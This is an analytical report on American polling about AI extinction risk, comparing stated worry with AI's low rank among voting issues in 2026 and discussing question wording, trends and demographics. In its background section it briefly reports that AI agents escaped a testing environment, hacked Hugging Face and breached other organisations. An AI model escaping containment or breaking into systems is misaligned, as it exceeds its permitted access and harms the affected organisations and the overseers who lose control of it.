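# Public worry about AI risk and public action on it: the gap, and the part played by fiction, humour and news

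## What the gap is and what would count as acting on the worry

Since 2023 American pollsters have regularly asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity, and large shares of the public have said that it could or that it probably will. Far fewer people name AI when pollsters ask about the country's main problems. *The Argument*, an American political magazine, measured both in one survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of the voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. The 25% in the title are those who said extinction was likely yet left AI out of their top two.

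So about 93% of the voters who expected extinction (25 of every 27) did not rank AI as a top issue, though rounding in the published percentages allows anything from roughly 89% to 96%. The other 7% or so make up about 2 points of the 6% of all voters who put AI in their top two. The remaining 4 points came from the 73% who did not expect extinction, or about 5% of that group. Voters who expected extinction therefore seem to have been only slightly more likely than the rest to treat AI as a leading issue, although with shares this small, rounding could hide a ratio as high as three to one. The title's "don't care" goes further than the data, since a voter may care about AI and rank it third.

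Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Alden, Minnesota, described something similar to Associated Press reporters in October 2026. In their report, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, his main concern was job losses, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock. He also said people relate to *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He is only one person, but he gave a reason for inaction that a ranking question cannot pick up.

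Stories of machines that turn on their makers are much older than the technology. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the origin of the word "robot", artificial workers kill nearly all of humanity, and Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023) credited science fiction with leading many people to associate AI with the killers of *The Terminator*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, which pushed AI into the US national conversation, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). In March 2023 researchers and executives, including Elon Musk, signed a letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. That May, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its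 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) also listed breaches of companies, research institutions and government agencies by several big firms' agents, and OpenAI's decision in September to cancel the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The same month Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him, but President Trump did not. In November the Democrats swept the midterm elections, and NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) reported that investors were worried that the data centres that run AI would face closer scrutiny.

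### Terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a machine takeover that left a few thousand survivors unable to rebuild. Mass unemployment is not an existential risk, because societies can recover from it. A *proximate harm* is near in time and easy to picture, such as a lost job, a higher power bill or a child hurt by a chatbot. Theusch's driverless trucks are another example.

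*Stated concern* is what a person says about a risk in answer to a survey question. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, 73% said they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. *Salience* is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high people rank it against other issues. Brad Carson, a former congressman who campaigns for AI regulation, told a reporter in an article republished by TechYes (2026) that many voters may not bring up AI spontaneously, but that worries about prices and jobs are "very salient" once somebody raises the subject. This report uses the word more strictly, so an issue that people think of only when prompted has low salience, even if they then feel strongly about it.

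A *framing effect* is a change in opinion caused by how someone presents a subject. A voter might support a bill when its sponsor describes it as keeping AI under human control, and oppose the same bill when a rival describes it as handing the lead to China.

The *attitude-behaviour gap* is the difference between what people say they think and what they do, as when someone who says flying is indefensible still flies to Spain every summer. *Costly action* is behaviour that takes money, time, effort or a forgone benefit. For example, the newsletter writer Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone when he quit Anthropic, had pledged to donate his equity.

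*Efficacy* is a person's belief that an available action would work and that they can carry it out. A resident who knows the county board votes on a data centre next Tuesday and thinks a large turnout will sway the vote has high efficacy, while Theusch has almost none.

A *reflective belief* is one that a person will assert and defend but does not routinely act on, whereas an *intuitive belief* does guide action. A man may sincerely argue that AI will wipe out humanity by 2050 and still pay into a pension that he cannot draw until 2055. His belief that the stove is hot is intuitive, so he keeps his hand away without having to argue for it.

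### Possibility, probability, worry and rank

A headline about Americans who fear extinction by AI may rest on any of four quite different questions.

The least demanding question is whether a catastrophe is possible. Reason reported that 61% of the 4,415 adults in a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll said that AI could threaten the future of civilization. A person could honestly agree with that whether they put the chance at one in ten thousand or nine in ten.

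Probability questions ask how likely the catastrophe is. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September 2026 offered graded answers. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These shares add up to 63%, which is the basis for the article's claim that more than half of Americans believe AI could wipe out humanity. But adding them turns a probability question back into a possibility question. "Moderate risk" may mean 30% to one respondent and 2% to another. The time frame also matters, because a risk spread over five centuries calls for different behaviour from the same risk within a decade. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) addressed this by asking 2,444 US adults about extinction within 10 years and, separately, within 50.

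People's worry about extinction by AI need not match how likely they think it is. Some may dread it while thinking it improbable, and others may think it likely but have made their peace with it. Rethink Priorities asked about worry in the same survey as the two probabilities, and also asked which threats to humanity's existence people thought most likely. Because all the answers come from one sample, an analyst can check whether the people who worry are also those who think extinction likely, which separate polls on worry and probability would not allow.

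An issue's rank depends on how much people worry about other issues and on how the question is asked. For Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), pollsters asked 1,012 likely voters to choose the single biggest issue "facing the country today" from 16 options, and then the second biggest. A voter can become much more anxious about AI and still give the same two answers if rent and health care worry her more. Longer lists show changes among lower-ranked issues. In a ranking of 39 issues that Gizmodo described, AI was only 29th but had gained more importance than any other issue.

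### Kinds of action

Deeds are harder to read than they look, because most of them have several possible motives.

Voting takes about an hour, but a ballot bundles AI with everything else a candidate stands for. Carson pointed out in the TechYes article that candidates do not clearly differ on AI, which makes it hard to vote on. In the Associated Press-NORC poll of September 2026 that Pointer reported, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do the better job with AI. The midterms of November 2026 still showed that AI can move votes. *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, cited exit polls in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a decisive or major factor. It attributed the success of campaigners for regulation to the way they translated an abstract fear of extinction into concerns about lost jobs, children's safety online and data centres in residential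 areas.

A vote against a data centre is an action on AI, but the voter may be objecting to noise rather than existential risk. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treated the fear of extinction and the opposition to data centres as "two distinct channels", because the questions seem distinct and the opposition to data centres is even more lopsided. That argument relies on totals, which don't show people's motives. Some voters who fear extinction may well oppose a data centre because it would speed up AI, and only a question about motive would identify them.

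Protest leaves less doubt about motive, because demonstrators state their reasons on their placards. Hundreds of people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in July 2026 and then marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos*. On 14 November the movement Stop The AI Race held rallies in some twenty cities to demand a treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities. The French news agency AFP, in La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, put the San Francisco crowd at about 150 and cited an organiser's figure of around a hundred for Paris. These numbers are small next to a quarter of the electorate, but few people protest about anything, so it is more useful to compare them with turnout for other causes that people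 say they care about.

Donations are easy to count, and a donor usually has to pick a cause. But the total is a poor guide to how the public acts, because a few rich people can supply most of it. ynet, for example, named AI engineers who had grown rich from the technology they feared among the members of the pro-regulation coalition. Changes to work or savings come closest to what ordinary people would do if they really expected the world to end. Leaving a well-paid laboratory job is one example, and giving up on a pension would be another.

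Refusing to use AI is the act people most readily demand of someone worried about it, but it may be the least informative. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who never use AI in everyday personal life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November 2025, and many of the remaining non-users may simply have had no use for it. Using AI doesn't prove indifference either. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher whom the Associated Press interviewed, regularly makes assignments with AI and is deeply concerned about its effects on children. Giving it up would add to her workload without making children safer.

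### When a low rank would be a contradiction

The suspicion behind this subject is that people who say they worry about AI don't fully believe it. As Zvi put it, "If you fully believed that, you would act differently." A low rank for AI among voters' concerns is not enough to prove this. Ranking questions have room for only one or two answers, are usually about the present, and encourage people to name problems that politicians might do something about this year. Other feared dangers also rank low. In a June 2026 survey of registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2026), about a third named the economy as the most important issue and 1% named climate, while AI was not listed separately among the answers. Ranks can also change quickly. Jain drew a parallel with the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, which had guaranteed a right to abortion. Polls had shown that the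 idea was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. This is a single precedent, and Jain thought it was too early to know the politics of AI.

Still, someone who sincerely expects extinction should give it a lot of weight. Suppose a voter uses "likely" to mean a 51% chance within fifty years. Spread evenly, that is about 1.4% a year (1 minus the fiftieth root of 0.49). Fewer than 1% of Americans die in a typical year. Taken literally, she thinks AI is more dangerous to the average American than all other causes of death combined, and extinction would kill her children too. If she still ranks the price of groceries as more important, that needs some explanation. She may not have meant the number, or she may see nothing she could do about it.

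To find a real contradiction, we would therefore need to know both what one person believes and what she did or didn't do. She would have to give extinction a substantial probability within a period she cares about, and rank preventing it above her other concerns. She would also need efficacy, meaning that she knows of a step she believes would help, such as calling her senator, and knows how to take it. The step would have to take no more time or money than she already spends guarding against smaller dangers, for example by buying flood insurance. If she then never made the call, her conduct would be at odds with her stated beliefs. Theusch's inaction is consistent with his beliefs, because he says no call would help.

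## How many people say they worry, and where they rank AI

Between mid-September and mid-October 2026, American pollsters ran at least eight national surveys that asked about AI. Some measured how much people worried about it and others how much it mattered to their vote. Few asked the same respondents about both, as *The Argument* had in June, so most of the evidence for the gap comes from comparing one pollster's worry figure with another's ranking. The reliability of that comparison depends on how closely the questions match.

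### How many people worry

Reuters/Ipsos questioned 4,506 adults online over six days ending on 5 October. CNA reports that 62% of the 3,526 registered voters among them said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. The margin of error was 2 points, so the majority is too large to be due to sampling error. But the question was only about whether this could happen.

Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). It asked how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Quinnipiac's headline figure of 73% combines the first two groups. People who say they are "somewhat concerned" about what "could potentially" happen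 aren't committing to much, so the 38% is probably a better count of those the idea really frightens.

Human misuse of AI worried more people than AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the same pattern among 2,051 adults whom YouGov interviewed on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others.

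Fewer people agree when polls ask them to rate the danger. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos on the risks that come with the growth of AI. In that poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% for the loss of many jobs. *The Argument* found that 27% called extinction likely, and the Politico poll found that 37% thought it almost certain or saw a significant risk. The wordings differ, but between a quarter and two-fifths of Americans seem willing to call extinction a serious prospect, roughly half the share who agree that AI could get out of control.

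Even that third may not mean it quite literally. In the same ABC poll, 34% saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, though it already does so for many people. That is barely more than the share who saw a high risk of extinction. While 57% called AI bad for society, respondents split almost evenly on whether it was good or bad for them personally (50% to 49%). People may judge AI's effect on society by what they hear and its effect on themselves by what they have seen. If so, voters can be gloomy about AI in general and still not think of it when deciding what matters in their own lives.

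AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. The Los Angeles Times reported that 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. People could answer "too fast" because of almost any worry, such as a parent's concern about homework or the concern that Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, could have had about his job.

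Pessimism was already widespread before that summer. For *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens from 17 February to 20 March and asked what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. Of these, 42% expected a negative impact, 17% a positive one and 32% equal measures of both. The survey also found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Even among the small group who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43% agreed, so wanting regulation is not a reliable sign of fear.

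### Where AI ranks

Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in October how important each of 16 issues was to their vote in the midterms. Voters rated each issue separately, so they could call AI very important without rating any other issue lower. Only 44% did so, and AI ranked 11th. The economy led with 84%, ahead of the future of democracy (73%) and health care (68%).

AI's exact rank means little, because its 44% was within three points of the figures for abortion (46%), gun policy (45%), the size of the federal government (43%) and climate policy (41%). Still, 44% is high for an issue that was barely part of the previous midterms, given that activists have organised around most of the others for decades.

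Vanguard's *US midterms* (2026) reports that Pew also found half of US adults very concerned about AI's role in the economy. That is close to the 44% of registered voters who called AI very important to their vote. The two groups differ, and the figures don't show that the same people gave both answers. Still, if they are a fair guide, economic worry about AI carries over into voting priorities far more than fear of extinction does.

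Other rankings put AI lower. On 8–12 October AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote. EconoTimes reports that 35% named AI, against 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. AP-NORC also asked registered voters what should be a high priority for the next Congress. According to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs*, about 4 in 10 chose new laws regulating AI, half as many as chose reducing living costs. About as many chose investigating the Trump administration as chose AI laws, and somewhat fewer chose ending military aid to Israel.

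Gallup asked about data-centre construction, a narrower topic than AI. It telephoned 1,057 registered voters on 1–19 October. UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* reports that 50% called the economy extremely important to their vote, the same share as for health care, and that climate change came last of 11 topics at 29%. EconoTimes puts data-centre construction at 30% in the same survey. A data centre matters most to people who live near a planned one, so a voter in central Boston could care a great deal about AI without rating data-centre construction extremely important.

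The percentages are even lower when people have to name an issue unprompted. Vanguard reports that in Pew's open-ended question, government ethics came second to the economy, with 9%. AI can therefore have had at most 9%, and may have had far less.

AI ranked higher in a September poll by Emerson, which placed AI regulation immediately after immigration and petrol prices among the factors in people's votes, according to UA.News' *Emerson ranked war with Iran first among voting factors*. Vanguard's account of the same poll lists the war, jobs, tariffs, petrol prices and immigration ahead of it, which would make AI regulation about sixth. Emerson's item was about regulating AI, and a voter who doesn't think much about AI may still want it regulated. The result is a reason not to treat "11th" as AI's true position, but Emerson, too, found several economic complaints above it.

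The first five rows of the table below measure worry, and the last four measure where people rank AI. All the surveys are from 2026.

| Pollster and dates | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result for AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, six days to 5 October | 3,526 registered voters | Whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% said it could | CNA |
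| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat | Quinnipiac University |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | Adults | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk | The Pulse of NH |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast | Los Angeles Times |
| Annenberg, 17 February–20 March | 1,330 adult citizens | AI's impact on the US over ten years | 42% negative, 17% positive | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
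| Pew, October | Registered voters | Importance of each of 16 issues to the midterm vote | 44% very important (economy 84%) | Pew Research Center |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | 1,119 adults | Most important issues in the vote | 35% (economy 85%) | EconoTimes |
| AP-NORC, October | Registered voters | High priorities for the next Congress | About 40% for AI laws (living costs about 80%) | National Herald |
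| Gallup, 1–19 October | 1,057 registered voters | Importance of data-centre construction to the vote | 30% extremely important (economy 50%) | EconoTimes |

### The trend since 2023

The share of Americans who believe AI could end in catastrophe has hardly changed since pollsters began asking. Reuters/Ipsos found 61% in May 2023 and 62% in October 2026, and CNA describes the August 2025 result as roughly the same. Only the 2025 and 2026 results are strictly comparable, because the 2023 poll asked about a threat to civilization and included people who were not registered to vote. But a large shift over three years would probably have shown up despite those differences. Most Americans who would ever accept that AI might be catastrophic seem to have done so within months of ChatGPT's launch.

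The fear that grew over part of that period was of near-term harm in everyday life. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reported that 55% of the 1,397 adults whom Quinnipiac polled by phone in mid-March 2026 thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. The share who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose 14 points to 70% over the same period.

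Figures from different pollsters can easily suggest a trend that isn't there. *Majority of Voters Alarmed by Speed of AI Innovation* (2026) reported a Fox News poll from January in which 60% of registered voters said that AI was moving too fast. The figure was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll that Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) covered in May, and 64% in an AP-NORC poll in September. The drop after May is more likely to come from pollsters asking different groups of people in slightly different ways than from a real fall in concern, especially since AI agents broke into a company's systems that summer.

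### Whether the summer of 2026 changed anything

The Hugging Face hack and the calls for a slowdown, between July and September, were a natural test of whether events change public opinion on AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the reports that major AI companies wanted to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. To see whether opinion changed, we need questions that a pollster asked in the same form before and after the events.

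Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life is the best of these. The figure was 55% in March and 53% in late September. The margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 3. A big jump in worry is therefore very unlikely, at least on this measure. But the question is poorly suited to measuring the effect of a hacking incident at a software company, because someone could become much more afraid of rogue AI without expecting it to harm their daily life.

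The Reuters/Ipsos question on whether AI could risk humankind's future is closer to the subject of the warnings, and responses to it were also flat. The readings are fourteen months apart, so they would miss a dip in spring followed by a recovery in autumn.

Another Reuters/Ipsos series did rise slightly. The Straits Times reports that 39% of adults in the September poll thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the question began in March. The August poll came after the Hugging Face disclosure, so the comparison mostly captures any effect of the resignations and the calls for a slowdown in September. If the August sample was about as large as September's, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 3 points about one time in nine, so the rise is weak evidence of a small effect.

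Opinion moved more on specific uses of AI. The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who opposed an AI data centre in their community rose from 65% in March to 72% in September, a change unlikely to be due to chance. Between August 2025 and October 2026, the share of voters who told Reuters/Ipsos that the government should not let AI choose military targets rose from 49% to 57%. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental effects also grew over the year to September, in polling by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute.

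People who changed their minds about AI in 2026 may have been reacting to power bills and air strikes rather than to rogue agents. Candidates campaigned on data centres all summer, and the war with Iran began in February. Birnbaum noted that before the March poll, reports had revealed that the Pentagon used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

It is harder to tell whether AI's rank rose. Pew compared its October ratings with those from before the 2022 midterms, so the comparison can't isolate a change over one summer, and the October figures from AP-NORC and Gallup are single readings. AI did rise in the 39-issue ranking that Gizmodo described. In June, before the incidents, 74% of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stricter AI rules, that AI would become a more important political issue. Together these figures make it plausible that AI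 was rising in the rankings anyway, but they don't show whether the summer sped up that rise.

### Other countries

Public First, a British research firm, asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their concerns for the next five years. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. Many described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety.

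This order is the reverse of the one in the United States, where immigration leads AI by 15 points in Pew's list of voting issues. The difference between countries may be the whole explanation, but the time frames also differ, since Pew asked about a vote only weeks away. If the time frame matters as much as it seems to, some of the low ranking of AI in American polls reflects a view that AI is a problem for later, and people who hold that view are not necessarily indifferent.

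People in richer countries were more pessimistic. The United States and Canada had the highest net share of people who thought AI would make society worse, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most hopeful, ahead of people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media linked the difference to expectations of economic growth in developing countries and to fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs in advanced ones. Part of the difference could also come from who answers surveys. In poorer countries, the people pollsters can reach most easily are often younger and better connected than their neighbours, and may have more to gain from AI.

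### Who worries more

Democrats worry more than Republicans on most measures. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. But the most extreme worry was equally common on both sides. According to Blaze Media, 17% of each side's 2024 voters told Politico's pollsters that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. A further 26% on the left and 17% on the right saw a significant risk. CBS News found that views on AI did not closely follow party.

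Supporters of the two parties also differ in how much AI matters to their vote. In Pew's survey, 54% of Democratic supporters and 34% of Republican supporters called it very important. Much of that 20-point difference has little to do with AI, because Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports this pattern in Gallup's survey. In Pew's, Democrats gave higher ratings to 12 of the 16 issues, and their ratings averaged about 13 points higher across the whole list. AI ranked 9th of the 16 among Democratic supporters and 12th among Republican supporters.

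The division is mild by American standards. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was smallest on AI regulation, though still 65 points. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

Women seem to be more worried than men. Among the 1,007 likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about AI. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, also listed women among the voters most in favour of developing AI cautiously.

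Polls differ on whether younger or older people worry more about AI. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. AP-NORC also found more concern among the under-30s than among people aged 60 or older. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) shows a wider gap in February and March, when 53% of those aged 18–29 expected AI's impact to be negative, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. The AI Policy Institute found the opposite, with 41% of voters aged 18–34 more concerned than excited, rising to 73% of those aged 65 and over.

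The institute's sample may explain why its result differs. It surveyed likely voters, and young people who are likely to vote in a midterm are not typical of their age group. It also recruited from online panels that anyone can join, and its age bands had only about 200 to 400 people each. Its question differed too. Young people can be excited about using AI and still expect it to damage the country, and a question that makes them choose between excitement and concern would hide that. Three surveys found the opposite, so young people are probably gloomier than older people about AI's effect on society, but the surveys conflict too much to support any theory based on age.

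Worry about AI differs little by income in the published figures. Majorities in every income group saw a high risk of job losses in the ABC poll, and similar majorities across income levels expected AI to widen inequality. Worry differs more by how much people use AI. In the Annenberg survey, 34% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who distrust it may avoid it.

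### Polls by campaigners

Two of the surveys here came from organisations with a stake in the answer, the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter of March 2023. The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and reported that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it was proven safe. Independent pollsters have found at least as much support for caution. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a 2025 survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. In that survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

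So campaigners do not seem to inflate the level of worry much, though their choice of questions still matters. The AI Policy Institute's report covers which rules voters prefer, how concerned they are and whether states should be free to regulate. None of its six sections compares AI with prices or health care, a comparison that makes public concern about AI look small.

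## What changes when the question changes

People's concern about human extinction can look high or low, depending on whether they have to weigh it against other issues. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 people, four in the United States and one in China, run between 2022 and 2024. The studies covered extinction from any cause, including AI. In July 2022, 62.7% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. In March 2024, another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. Only transport and car crashes ranked lower.

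Sixth place reflects the views of few of those 251 people. If they had spread their answers evenly over the eight places, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) would have been about 2.3. The actual figure was 2.73, so the answers must have bunched towards the two ends, with a fair number of people putting extinction at or near the top and more putting it at or near the bottom. A low average rank can therefore come from a divided public as well as from an indifferent one.

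### Statements that are easy to accept

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Some respondents agree to be polite, and others to finish the survey sooner. A voter who agrees that AI threatens humanity might also agree, if asked, that people exaggerate AI's dangers. Pollsters can check for this by giving half the sample the opposite statement, or avoid it by making people choose between two claims.

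The 2022 sample shows that agreeing with a survey statement can mean little. Coleman and colleagues asked the same 185 people how likely extinction was, and how likely it would have to be this century to become the very highest priority. For 71.4% of them, the required likelihood was higher than their own estimate, so by their own numbers extinction should not yet have been the highest priority. But 62.7% of the sample agreed that it should be. Because the two shares add up to 134%, at least 34% of the sample, or about 63 people, must have given both answers. Some of them may have been bad with percentages rather than too ready to agree. Either way, a pollster who asked only the agree/disagree question would have recorded them as people who put extinction first.

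Days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in 2023, Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 American adults. From their answers, it estimated that 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, while 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers, which offsets the tendency to pick whichever comes first. But they showed nobody a statement making the opposite claim, so agreement bias may have inflated both majorities.

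The wording also put some people off. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked a new sample to explain their answers, and 31.2% disagreed with the statement. Of these, 36% wrote that other things mattered more, 23.4% that AI would not cause extinction and 21.6% that AI was not a threat yet. Only 2.9% dismissed the fear as science fiction. Many objected to the statement's comparison of AI with nuclear war and pandemics. Someone who finds that comparison absurd may still want strict rules on AI, so the 26% who disagreed are not all indifferent.

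One respondent who thought the danger was far off pointed out that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably transcribe dictated text messages. That objection was much weaker by October 2026, after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. But Reuters/Ipsos found that the share of people who said AI could end in catastrophe was about the same as in 2023. Perhaps the doubters' views had never depended on the state of the technology, or perhaps they had found other reasons for doubt.

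### "Could", "likely" and "worried"

A YouGov poll in 2023 found that 17% of Americans thought it very likely that AI would cause human extinction and 27% thought it somewhat likely. The question set no time limit. Rethink Priorities, whose April survey set limits, estimated that 22% of the public thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within 10. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because "somewhat likely" is arguably weaker than "moderately likely".

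In the 2026 polls, about half as many people called extinction a serious prospect as said AI could put humanity's future at risk. A voter who thinks extinction is possible but unlikely has little reason to change her vote, just as people who accept that a dam upstream could fail don't usually move house. Counting her as someone who fails to act on her fears makes the gap between worry and action look wider than it is.

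The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. In the YouGov poll, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that someone who says this might mean that the outcome is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. The organization instead asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. In June, 68% worried only a little or not at all.

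Yet in April 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it. Since 72% of adults hardly worried and 51% wanted a pause, at least 23% must have been in both groups. The two views are consistent. People who want fire codes for tall buildings seldom think about fires, and a survey of their daily worries would be a poor guide to how they would vote on the codes.

Support for caution varies less with question wording than worry does. YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour of a pause, depending on the version of the question. Rethink Priorities found 51% using a more neutral text that included the views of technology leaders who disagreed. In 2025, 64% told the Future of Life Institute that they opposed building superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and in September 2026 the same share told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

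Daily worry has probably grown since 2023. In the April survey, people's worry was tied more closely to expecting net harm from AI than to expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested that people can picture a lost job more easily than the end of humanity. At the time, 48% of the public expected more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. By March 2026, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The questions differ, but if expecting harm makes people worry, many more Americans now worry about AI from day to day, even if no more expect extinction.

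### With and without a prompt

A list of answers can bring to mind dangers that people would not have thought of themselves. In summer 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 58% of the public would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% asteroids or other cosmic events. Only 9% would name AI. When YouGov offered a list in 2023 and let people choose up to three causes, 17% chose AI.

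Nearly everyone in the 2024 survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two from a list. Other things being equal, every cause should therefore have had a larger share in the 2024 survey, which had no list. Climate change did, with 58% against YouGov's 38%. AI had a smaller share, so about half of those who would pick it from a list probably wouldn't have thought of it, or would have felt silly writing it down. An earlier open question by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, found similar shares, with 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents naming AI.

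A little evidence suggests that people hide the belief. In its April 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities also asked Americans to guess what share of the public thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% held that view themselves. Some people may attribute to others an opinion they are embarrassed to admit, or people may be bad at guessing what strangers think.

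All these open-ended questions were asked before the summer of 2026, and more people may think of AI unprompted now. But at most 9% can have named it when Pew asked about voting issues that October.

### Answers made up on the spot

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey answers don't express opinions. Researchers had interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and on some issues many of them switched sides between interviews with no sign that events had changed their minds. Converse concluded that these people had no real view and had made up an answer because an interviewer asked. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

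Non-attitudes are hard to spot in an ordinary poll, because people who switch answers at random in one direction cancel out those who switch in the other. The Reuters/Ipsos figure has been steady since 2023, but that does not prove that the same Americans held the belief throughout. A pollster would have to question the same people again to find out.

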